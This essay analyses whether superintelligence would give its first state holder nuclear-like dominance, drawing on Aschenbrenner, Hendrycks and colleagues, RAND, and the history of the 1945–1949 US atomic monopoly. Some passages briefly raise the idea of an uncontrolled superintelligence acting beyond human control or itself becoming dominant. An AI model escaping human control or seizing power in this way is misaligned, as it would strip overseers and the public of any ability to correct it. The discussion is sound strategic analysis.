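# Superintelligence as a strategic asset comparable to nuclear weapons

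## The claim and the assumptions it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Since 2024, some strategists, AI developers and politicians, most of them American, have argued that the first state to possess it would gain power comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. They expect that state to gain advantages in several fields at once, including armed force, biotechnology, space and the economy, and many of them conclude that the United States must develop superintelligence before China does.

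Nobody can test this claim directly, because nobody has a superintelligence. But it depends on narrower assumptions, such as those about how fast research turns into weapons or how long a technical lead lasts. History, theory and some recent evidence bear on these assumptions.

### Who makes the claim

The fullest statement of the claim is in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A state with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. If they worked day and night on military technology, they could compress a century of progress into less than a decade. He compares this to an army going from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple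 of years, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, then to stealth and precision weapons. Robots would also automate physical labour, economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and the leading country could build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks even a nuclear arsenal would probably not protect a rival, because better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its forces, and missile defences would stop whatever it still managed to fire.

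Aschenbrenner gives two versions of this claim. In one, a lead of a couple of years gives the leading state time to build the factories and new weapons that bring it "complete dominance". In the other, AI progresses so rapidly that a lead of months could be enough. Even before they were widely deployed, the first superintelligent systems might hack and shut down rival militaries, or threaten every opposing leader with a small drone swarm.

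In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang distinguish two advantages that superintelligence could give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. It might achieve this with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" on power would upset the nuclear balance itself and leave rivals subject to one state's will. This would require something like a way to see submarines through the ocean, or a missile shield that stopped any retaliation. They compare the advantage of a state that alone held superintelligence to that of the Spanish conquerors of Mexico over the Aztecs. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they do not conclude that the United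 States must win the race. They think rivals would sabotage any such bid, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

AI companies have made their own versions of the claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of what it calls the "dominance doctrine", several of them from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies may be able to turn AI superiority into a "durable advantage", and that an optimistic outcome could be an "eternal 1991". Anthropic made a similar commercial claim in a pitch to investors, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

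The idea became a policy proposal in Washington within months of Aschenbrenner's essays. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, and the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the top priority in US defence procurement, for items that the AI industry needs. All 12 commissioners voted to submit the report. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". Asked about humans losing control of such a system, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

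In its next annual report, the Commission wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy and enable breakthroughs in materials, energy and medicine, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The claim is mainly about quantum technology, with AI mentioned in parentheses.

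President Trump gave the shortest version in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Bolt's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) presented the line as part of Trump's answer to people who warn of catastrophe, and Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* took it as a reason for not slowing down. The slogan does not mention superintelligence or nuclear weapons, or specify what the winner gets. The policy statements of these years therefore endorse being first, but they do not set out the whole of Aschenbrenner's argument, let alone endorse it.

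### The terms

AGI means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans, though usage varies. Rendall and colleagues set the bar at the most competent humans, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission set it higher still, at systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The Commission's definition is closer to superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues suggest could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

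An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capability rises far faster than before. AI systems help design better AI systems, which then help even more, and this loop may include chip design and manufacture as well as software. An intelligence explosion matters to the claim because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that once AI does most of the research, the gap between the leader and everyone else can only widen.

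The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "decisive strategic advantage" into the debate with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder of such an advantage could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the level required depends on the age, since technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also says that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the holder might have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

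Writers often slide between a decisive strategic advantage and three lesser things:

- A first-mover advantage is any benefit from having a technology before others, however small or brief. Britain had one when it launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 and made older battleships obsolete, its own included. Germany launched its first comparable ship in 1908.
- Military superiority is the ability to beat a particular opponent, as the US-led coalition beat Iraq in 1991. The victory gave the United States no means of disarming Russia.
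- Hegemony is leadership of the international system, with a large say in its rules. The United States held that position in the 1990s, while other nuclear powers kept their arsenals and China kept growing.

Amodei's "eternal 1991" is a lasting hegemony of this kind. It could also be a decisive strategic advantage, depending on what the hegemon could do to a state that refused to comply.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a possible moratorium on superintelligence, represents first-mover advantage as a "winner's advantage" between 0, where coming first brings nothing, and 1, where the winner takes everything. Aschenbrenner's claim implies a value at or very near 1. Kuiken's remark about the first mover is compatible with almost any value above 0.

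### Where the claim sits among the security problems of AGI

Dominance by the first holder is only part of what worries national security planners about advanced AI. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, drew up a list of five problems in February 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a Senate subcommittee the following month:

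1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly yield a decisive weapon, such as a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change the terms of military competition, for example between hiding and finding or between precision and mass, and so alter the global balance of power.
3. Empowered nonexperts: AGI might coach people without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
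4. Artificial entities: an AGI might act with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, possibly beyond human control.
5. Instability: the race for AGI might itself bring on a conflict.

The dominance claim is about wonder weapons and systemic shifts. A wonder weapon favours the state that gets it first, but a systemic shift may favour a different one. Mitre told the senators that, judging by the record of military innovation, being able to adopt a new technology matters more than being the first to make the breakthrough.

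Instability can arise without a wonder weapon. Mitre warned that states' beliefs about a first-mover advantage could become as critical as the technology. RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to the development of an AGI provide a little evidence for this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the government's normal processes.

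### The six assumptions

Amadori and colleagues split the dominance doctrine into three steps. First, automated AI research gives one actor a lead that nobody can close. Second, that actor turns its lead into a decisive strategic advantage. Third, it uses that advantage to neutralise its opponents. All three steps, they note, depend on the belief that the operators can keep the system under control. These steps contain six propositions that a reader could accept or reject separately.

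1. Breadth: one system raises capability in every field that depends on research, planning or skilled work. This is what sets superintelligence apart from stealth or hypersonic missiles in Aschenbrenner's argument. A state that falls behind in one or two such technologies can make up for it elsewhere, but not if it falls behind in all of them together. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe superintelligence as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation".

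2. Conversion: ideas quickly become weapons, products and infrastructure. Somebody has to build, test and field whatever the automated scientists invent, and Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories that multiply rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the contrary view, on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of drones and other key weapons, and robotics is advancing too slowly for AI to supply them soon.

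3. Deterrence overcome: the gains defeat nuclear retaliation. The leader must be able to destroy, disable or intercept so much of a rival's arsenal that the rival's threat to strike back no longer restrains it.

4. Durability: rivals cannot catch up in time, which here means before the leader has made its position permanent. An intelligence explosion would help the leader. Theft would help everyone else, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state able to steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, could close the gap without repeating the research.

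5. Non-interference: rivals cannot or will not stop the leader. Any state on its way to dominance passes through a period in which others can see what is coming and still have their forces intact. They must be unable to sabotage the project then, or too frightened or too slow to try.

6. Control: the holder can direct the system. The machine has to do what its owners intend, including when they ask it to plan the subjugation of other states.

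Some game theory helps to show how much depends on the third assumption. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. In the nuclear case, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than a threshold value:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the loss from making the attempt. For illustration, take I = 1 and D = 100. If the strike works nine times in ten, the prize must be worth about 12 to justify the attack. If it works one time in ten, the prize must be worth 910. As π approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit and no prize justifies the attack, which is how nuclear deterrence works. In the paper's AGI race, the equation no longer applies because the leader dominates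 the second mover "across all domains" and the loser has nothing credible to retaliate with. A state gains no safety by waiting, so it races. This conclusion follows from the assumption of deterrence overcome, which is that the loser cannot strike back.

### What is left if an assumption fails

The full claim needs all six, but a reader who rejects one of them is rarely left with nothing.

If the assumption of breadth fails, and AI becomes superhuman in some fields but stays ordinary in others, a state could still gain a formidable weapon in one domain, such as Mitre's cyber strike. AI would then resemble the technologies that Aschenbrenner calls desirable but not strictly necessary, and a rival could try to compensate with strength in other domains.

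If the conversion assumption fails, the leading state knows much more than its rivals but can put that knowledge to use only slowly. Superintelligence would then resemble a general-purpose technology like electricity, which improves many sectors but needs complementary changes in each. The state that best reorganises its industry and armed forces would gain the advantage, and it might not be the state that built the system.

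A leader that could not defeat nuclear deterrence would have what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance". It might still win any conventional war, outgrow its competitors and coerce the many states that have no nuclear weapons. But it could not impose its will on a state that could still destroy its cities, so it would lack a decisive strategic advantage as defined above.

Durability is how long the leader stays ahead. If rivals catch up within a few years, the leader has a first-mover advantage and perhaps a period in which it could do something drastic. How much that period matters depends on whether the leader is willing to act, which is a political question as much as a technical one.

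Non-interference is different because its failure would not make superintelligence less valuable. Superintelligence might well give a state everything Aschenbrenner expects if rivals left that state alone, but it would be so valuable that rivals would not let any state hold it undisturbed. The claim would then explain why governments spy on and threaten one another's AI projects, but it would no longer predict that one of them becomes dominant.

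If the state cannot control a superintelligence, the system may be as powerful as claimed, but the state does not have that power. Rendall and colleagues write that a decisive advantage could turn the anarchy of international relations into a hierarchy, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence "might itself become the hierarch". Amadori and colleagues observe that people who expect loss of control largely share the dominance camp's view of how far and how fast AI will advance. The losses would extend beyond the state that built the system, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats them as a harm to both developer and rival, and allows that harm to exceed the whole value of a safe win.

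The assumptions also trade off against one another. Aschenbrenner's version with a two-year lead depends mostly on conversion, since the leader has to build new industries and new armed forces before its rivals recover. His version with a lead of months needs much less building, because hacking requires no factories and a drone swarm aimed only at a rival's leaders requires few. But those tools would have to be enough on their own to paralyse a nuclear power, and the government using them would be risking everything on a system it had possessed for only months.

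## What the atomic monopoly gave the United States, 1945–1949

For a little over four years, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. American scientists tested the first one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and Soviet scientists tested theirs in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. This period is the closest thing to a historical test of whether a first mover can dominate its rivals. The test somewhat favors that idea, because the United States also came out of the Second World War with the world's largest economy and almost no damage at home, while the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people.

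### The arsenal and its limits

The American arsenal was tiny at first. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher one. Yields are in megatons. One megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield, megatons | Weapons (Gartner) |
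|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) plots the official figures by fiscal year, which then ended on 30 June. If Gartner counted at the end of the calendar year, that would explain part of the gap. Vaynman and Williams (2005) give 200 weapons for 1949, between the two. All of these counts fall short of the approximately 400 bombs that military planners estimated it would take to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The official count did not pass 400 until 1951.

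The number of bombs also overstates what the United States could have used. When President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, the armed forces lacked teams to assemble even the few bombs they had. Production was slow too. After the war, engineers wanted to redesign the Nagasaki bomb to make it easier to produce. Norris, Cochran and Arkin report in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* that the engineers were short of critical parts and had no acceptable explosive castings until April 1947. The resulting bomb, the Mark III, was too heavy, took a long time to assemble and had a weak tail. Tests in the spring of 1948 proved a better core, which gave 75 percent more yield from the same material. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark IV, went into production only in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

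*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. The bomb's size and weight required specially modified aircraft and specially trained crews, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air*. By 1947, Jacob Battle writes, Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out an atomic attack, was at half strength in manpower. It had 22 B-29s that could carry the bomb and no access to the weapons. Most Soviet targets were also out of the B-29's range from the United States, so the crews would have needed bases in Britain or elsewhere.

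Few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon, the principal author of the law that put the weapons under civilian control, said that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer.

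### What the United States got from it

The United States dropped the only atomic bombs ever used in war on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Between the two bombings, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan and invaded Manchuria. The Japanese government announced its surrender on 15 August, and historians still disagree about why. Sadao Asada argued in 1998 that the shock of the bombs gave the emperor and the ministers who wanted peace the opportunity they needed. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), gave more weight to the Soviet attack, which ended the Japanese leaders' hope that Moscow would mediate. The official US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered by November even without the bombs or the Soviet attack.

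Those shocks came within four days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. But even if the bombs were decisive, Japan had already lost its navy and was under blockade, and the Soviet Union was in nothing like that condition.

American officials tried to use the monopoly in diplomacy as well. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control the world's dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mining, and inspect every country. It would punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Soviet diplomats replied that existing bombs should be destroyed first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan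 was never adopted.

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control of atomic weapons largely because they disagreed about the order of steps. Under the American plan, Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors and stop his bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing. The monopoly gave the United States something valuable to trade, but it also gave Stalin a reason to want his own bomb before agreeing to anything.

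The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from consolidating its hold on Eastern Europe. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, easier to deal with. Molotov joked about the bomb in Byrnes's pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years, communists took full control in Poland, Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary, and in February 1948 they seized power in Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons during this time, but its army was in or near these countries.

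In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s to Britain the next month. Many people took this as an atomic threat, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The United States and Britain supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The atomic monopoly did not deter him from starting the blockade. It may have helped keep him from escalating, since Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, but he had other reasons to avoid a war with the United States so soon after World War II.

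Historians have found little sign that Stalin planned to invade Western Europe, so the absence of an invasion is weak evidence that the bomb prevented one.

### Why the monopoly did not become permanent

The Soviet Union could retaliate without atomic weapons. Demobilization had cut the American armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet army had 175 divisions. Many were well below full strength, but few doubted that they could push far into Western Europe.

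In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would accomplish. They expected it to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from overrunning parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. So even if the United States had used the bomb while no other country had one, it could have lost the places it most wanted to protect.

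The American monopoly was also shorter than the country's leaders expected. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, partly because of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. If he is right, espionage shortened the monopoly by two or three years. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make its own plutonium.

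American officials learned of the Soviet test from radioactive samples collected by weather aircraft with special paper filters. Even then, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, some senior officials needed further intelligence before they believed that the monopoly was over. Truman announced the news on 23 September, and *Nuclear Test Detonations Officially Announced* (1957) lists the test under that date.

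Some prominent people had wanted the United States to act before the Soviet Union got the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the United States and its allies should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons. He thought Stalin would probably give way, but was prepared for war if Stalin refused. Russell reasoned that a war while only one side had the bomb would be terrible, but much less so than a later war in which both sides had it. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, was blunter. *Life* magazine's obituary quoted him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" By then the monopoly had ended, though the Soviet Union had only a handful of bombs.

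Truman's government rejected the idea of a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. NSC-68, the strategy paper that his advisers wrote in 1950, said that such an attack would be repugnant to many Americans. It also said that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders give in, and that they could still use their army to dominate most of Eurasia. Because the moral and practical objections both weighed against an attack, it is hard to know how much the moral one mattered. Nobody can say what Truman would have decided if his generals had promised a quick and certain victory.

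In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thinks the United States may have had, or could have obtained, a decisive military advantage in these years. He describes two ways it might have made its position permanent. It could have built bombs as fast as possible, then threatened to destroy the industry behind any other country's nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong world government with sole control of nuclear weapons, and he treats the Baruch Plan as an attempt at something like this. He also lists reasons a human organisation might not use such an advantage, including uncertainty, internal disagreement and the losses a takeover would involve, which might deter an artificial agent less.

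The stockpile figures count against Bostrom's first route, at least in the time available. An all-out effort would certainly have produced more than 170 bombs by 1949, but it would have had to begin in 1945 or 1946, when engineers were still short of parts and Truman did not yet know how few bombs he had. To keep the monopoly, the United States would also have had to maintain the threat indefinitely, using inspectors or bombers to stop every future nuclear programme in every country.

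### The nuclear revolution

The nuclear revolution thesis concerns the later period, when both sides had large nuclear forces. The thesis is that secure second-strike forces make it impractical to conquer a nuclear state, whatever the balance of other forces. A force is secure if enough of it would survive an attack to do terrible damage in return.

The political scientist James Fearon restates the thesis in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks people often wrongly attribute the revolution to the sheer power of thermonuclear bombs. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argues that it matters more that a state can use these weapons against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. In earlier wars, an invader usually had to beat the defending forces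 before it could do as it liked with the people behind them, but a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even if it loses every battle.

Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that if neither side can protect itself, neither can win an all-out war in any meaningful sense, and an advantage in warheads or tanks no longer brings the political gains it once did. He therefore expected leaders to be cautious, direct crises between nuclear powers to be rare, and the side defending the status quo to have an advantage, because it usually cares more about keeping what it has than the challenger does about taking it.

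Fearon compares the old form of conflict to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger and more skilful contestant usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the two sides bid in risk. The winner is the side willing to accept a higher chance of nuclear war, or some actual nuclear damage, for the thing in dispute. A state losing on the battlefield can always raise its bid, so the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of forces. War is still possible, and the danger is greatest where both sides care intensely, as over Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir or Taiwan.

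His example is North Korea, which has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 percent of that of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and a minuscule economy compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, but North Korea's nuclear weapons allow it to deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has had no noticeable success in making Kim Jong Un give up his weapons programme. Kim plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

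The United States would start from a harder position than Truman did in 1945 if it sought a similar monopoly with superintelligence, because its main rivals now have hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, whereas the Soviet Union had none then.

### Whether superiority still counts

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think the nuclear revolution may be reversible. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that arsenals could have survived an attack during the Cold War because missiles were inaccurate and mobile launchers were hard to find, and that technology has been weakening both protections. They calculate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened missile silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent in 2017. Better sensors also make mobile missiles and submarines harder to hide.

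The silo calculation is the stronger part of the case because everyone knows where the silos are. Finding every mobile weapon at once is a different problem, and much of the argument about superintelligence depends on whether AI could solve it. Still, Lieber and Press make it difficult to treat a secure second strike as permanent. It depends on what each side builds, and a poor state with few weapons may not keep up.

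Matthew Kroenig argues that nuclear superiority matters even if neither side can disarm the other, because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one in a crisis. To test this, he studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. He divided them into pairs of opponents and counted each pair twice, once from each side, which gave 52 observations. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he reported that the state with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 54 percent of cases and the state with the smaller one in 15 percent.

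Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for threats from states without nuclear weapons. After allowing for other differences between the cases, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that targets don't believe a state would use them to enforce an ordinary demand because it would suffer enormous political damage.

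These results conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another and counted successful defence as a win, while Sechser and Fuhrmann studied only demands for change, many of them aimed at states without nuclear weapons. A larger arsenal could help a state stand firm in a nuclear crisis but do little to extract concessions in ordinary disputes. Both studies also have weaknesses. Kroenig's 52 observations come from 26 pairs of opponents, many of them the United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly, so a few debatable judgements about who won could change his result. Sechser and Fuhrmann can count only threats that somebody made, though they tried to correct for the bias this can create. If weaker states give way before anyone threatens them, nuclear weapons will look less useful than they are.

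Sechser and Fuhrmann's study is the better guide to the years 1945 to 1949, because the Soviet Union did not yet have nuclear weapons. Consistent with the study's result, Stalin conceded very little to the world's only nuclear power, apparently because he did not expect Truman to destroy Soviet cities over the government of Romania or the status of Berlin.

### What a single case can and cannot show

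The monopoly is a counterexample to the rule that sole possession of a revolutionary weapon brings dominance. It also shows how a lead can run out before its holder can use it. The United States had a monopoly only while its atomic weapons were scarce and awkward, and it had a nuclear rival by the time they matured. The whole American stockpile of 1949 had a yield of 4.19 megatons, less than half that of the single thermonuclear device American scientists exploded in 1952, as Norris and colleagues describe. By 1955 the official total was about 2,880 megatons.

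Later leads did not last either. Norris lists the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and greater accuracy as advances that Americans hoped would give them a lasting edge, and the Soviet Union eventually matched them all. Soviet scientists tested their first thermonuclear device nine months after the American one, but did not test a full two-stage design until November 1955. These examples suggest a pattern more strongly than one case would, but they all involve the same two rivals and the same family of weapons.

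The outcome after 1945 is not a basis for calculating odds for a different technology. If Soviet scientists had needed ten more years, Truman's successors would have had thousands of bombs and no nuclear opponent, and the argument for preventive war would have been much harder to dismiss on practical grounds. The outcome also depended on who held the monopoly. An elected government in a country tired of war, with allies in the path of the Soviet army, chose not to attack. No dictator has held the same monopoly, and Stalin might have used it differently.

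## How superintelligence resembles a nuclear weapon and how it differs

Stalin could hold out against the American monopoly partly because an atomic bomb is useful for little except destruction. It is hard to tell from the comparison with nuclear weapons whether superintelligence would have the same weakness, because people use the comparison to make three different claims. They may mean that superintelligence would give its owner as much power as the bomb (magnitude), that this power would work in a similar way (structure), or that superintelligence could do as much harm (danger). One claim can be true without the others. For example, an engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear war without giving its maker any power that a government could use.

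### Magnitude, structure and danger

People who expect the first holder of superintelligence to dominate usually compare the size of its advantage with the advantage nuclear weapons gave. Aschenbrenner writes that the advantage would be "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", but he attributes it to billions of automated researchers, which have no nuclear counterpart. Iskander Rehman makes the same comparison more cautiously in his article for the Modern War Institute. He writes that if superintelligence produced a wonder weapon or transformed economic growth, the analogy with the nuclear revolution, "in its momentousness", would appear compelling.

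Critics mostly dispute the structural similarity between AI and nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) write of AI: "It's not a weapon at all. It's a general-purpose technology." Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that "the differences between the two technologies are more significant than the similarities", but they list catastrophic risk, a revolution in warfare and mutual assured destruction among the similarities. A 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"), also grants that advanced AI is enormously powerful and could change the global balance of power, but disputes that governments could control it as they have controlled nuclear weapons.

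So the two sides can both be right. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because they make a structural comparison when they model MAIM on mutual assured destruction. The critics are mainly arguing about whether the world should set up an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but their arguments also matter for dominance. If AI is too hard for an international agency to contain, the state that builds it first may not be able to contain it either.

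The public most often hears superintelligence compared to nuclear weapons because of its danger. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that they often justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* likens the harm from AI more to a nuclear winter than to a nuclear attack, because it would come through uncertain failures that cascade across global systems. In either case, the danger is little evidence of a first-mover advantage, because a harm that the owner cannot aim gives the owner no power over others.

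Some officials compare AI development to the Manhattan Project rather than comparing AI to the bomb itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy has "won out" over at least fifty others, and cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She objects that commentators have paid too little attention to who commands the technology, how safety differs between the two fields, and how the Manhattan Project framing affects policy. In her view, the US government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

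### Property by property

Most of the evidence on structure comes from the AI of the 2020s. Superintelligence might not share all of that AI's properties, so each of the following comparisons is partly a guess.

A nuclear weapon has one use, and nuclear technology has few. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or to be military uses other than weapons, such as helping officers make decisions. Nuclear engineers can also separate peaceful work from military work, because a power reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium. Klyman and Piliero find no such separation in AI, because a system that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

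If superintelligence is this general, first-mover dominance is more likely. The atomic bomb was too drastic to be a credible threat in most disputes. A state far ahead in every field could make smaller, credible threats, such as shutting down a port or winning a border war. It could also gain a great deal through trade and invention without threatening anyone.

The next difference is how easily rivals can detect the capability. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that the United States had the bomb, and American aircraft found traces of the first Soviet test soon after it took place. Rehman doubts that either the United States or China will have good enough intelligence to tell when the other has reached superintelligence, or when its AI has begun to improve itself. He points out that Sputnik surprised Americans in 1957 and that the low cost of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised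 them again. Even a system's owners might take a while to agree on whether it was superintelligent.

Horowitz and Kahn question whether there is a threshold. Owning even an old, crude nuclear weapon greatly changes a state's position in the world, but they see AI as more like engines or aircraft carriers, whose value depends on how well they perform. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, but they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven".

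Gradual progress makes dominance less likely, because a rival with last year's system would have much of what the leader has. But if there is a threshold that outsiders cannot see, the leader might cross it before rivals think of interfering, which could make dominance more likely. The leader still could not coerce anyone who did not believe in its advantage, and it might not be sure of that advantage either.

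Nuclear weapons and AI both depend on finite physical inputs, which Klyman and Piliero consider the last important similarity between the technologies. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI system needs chips, data and algorithms, but only the chips are physical things that a government could count and lock up. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero estimated that the United States and China together had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

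Horowitz and Kahn think chips are a poor equivalent to plutonium. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates their production, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Even so, smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Some researchers still want to govern AI through its hardware. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour this approach, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because chips are not radioactive.

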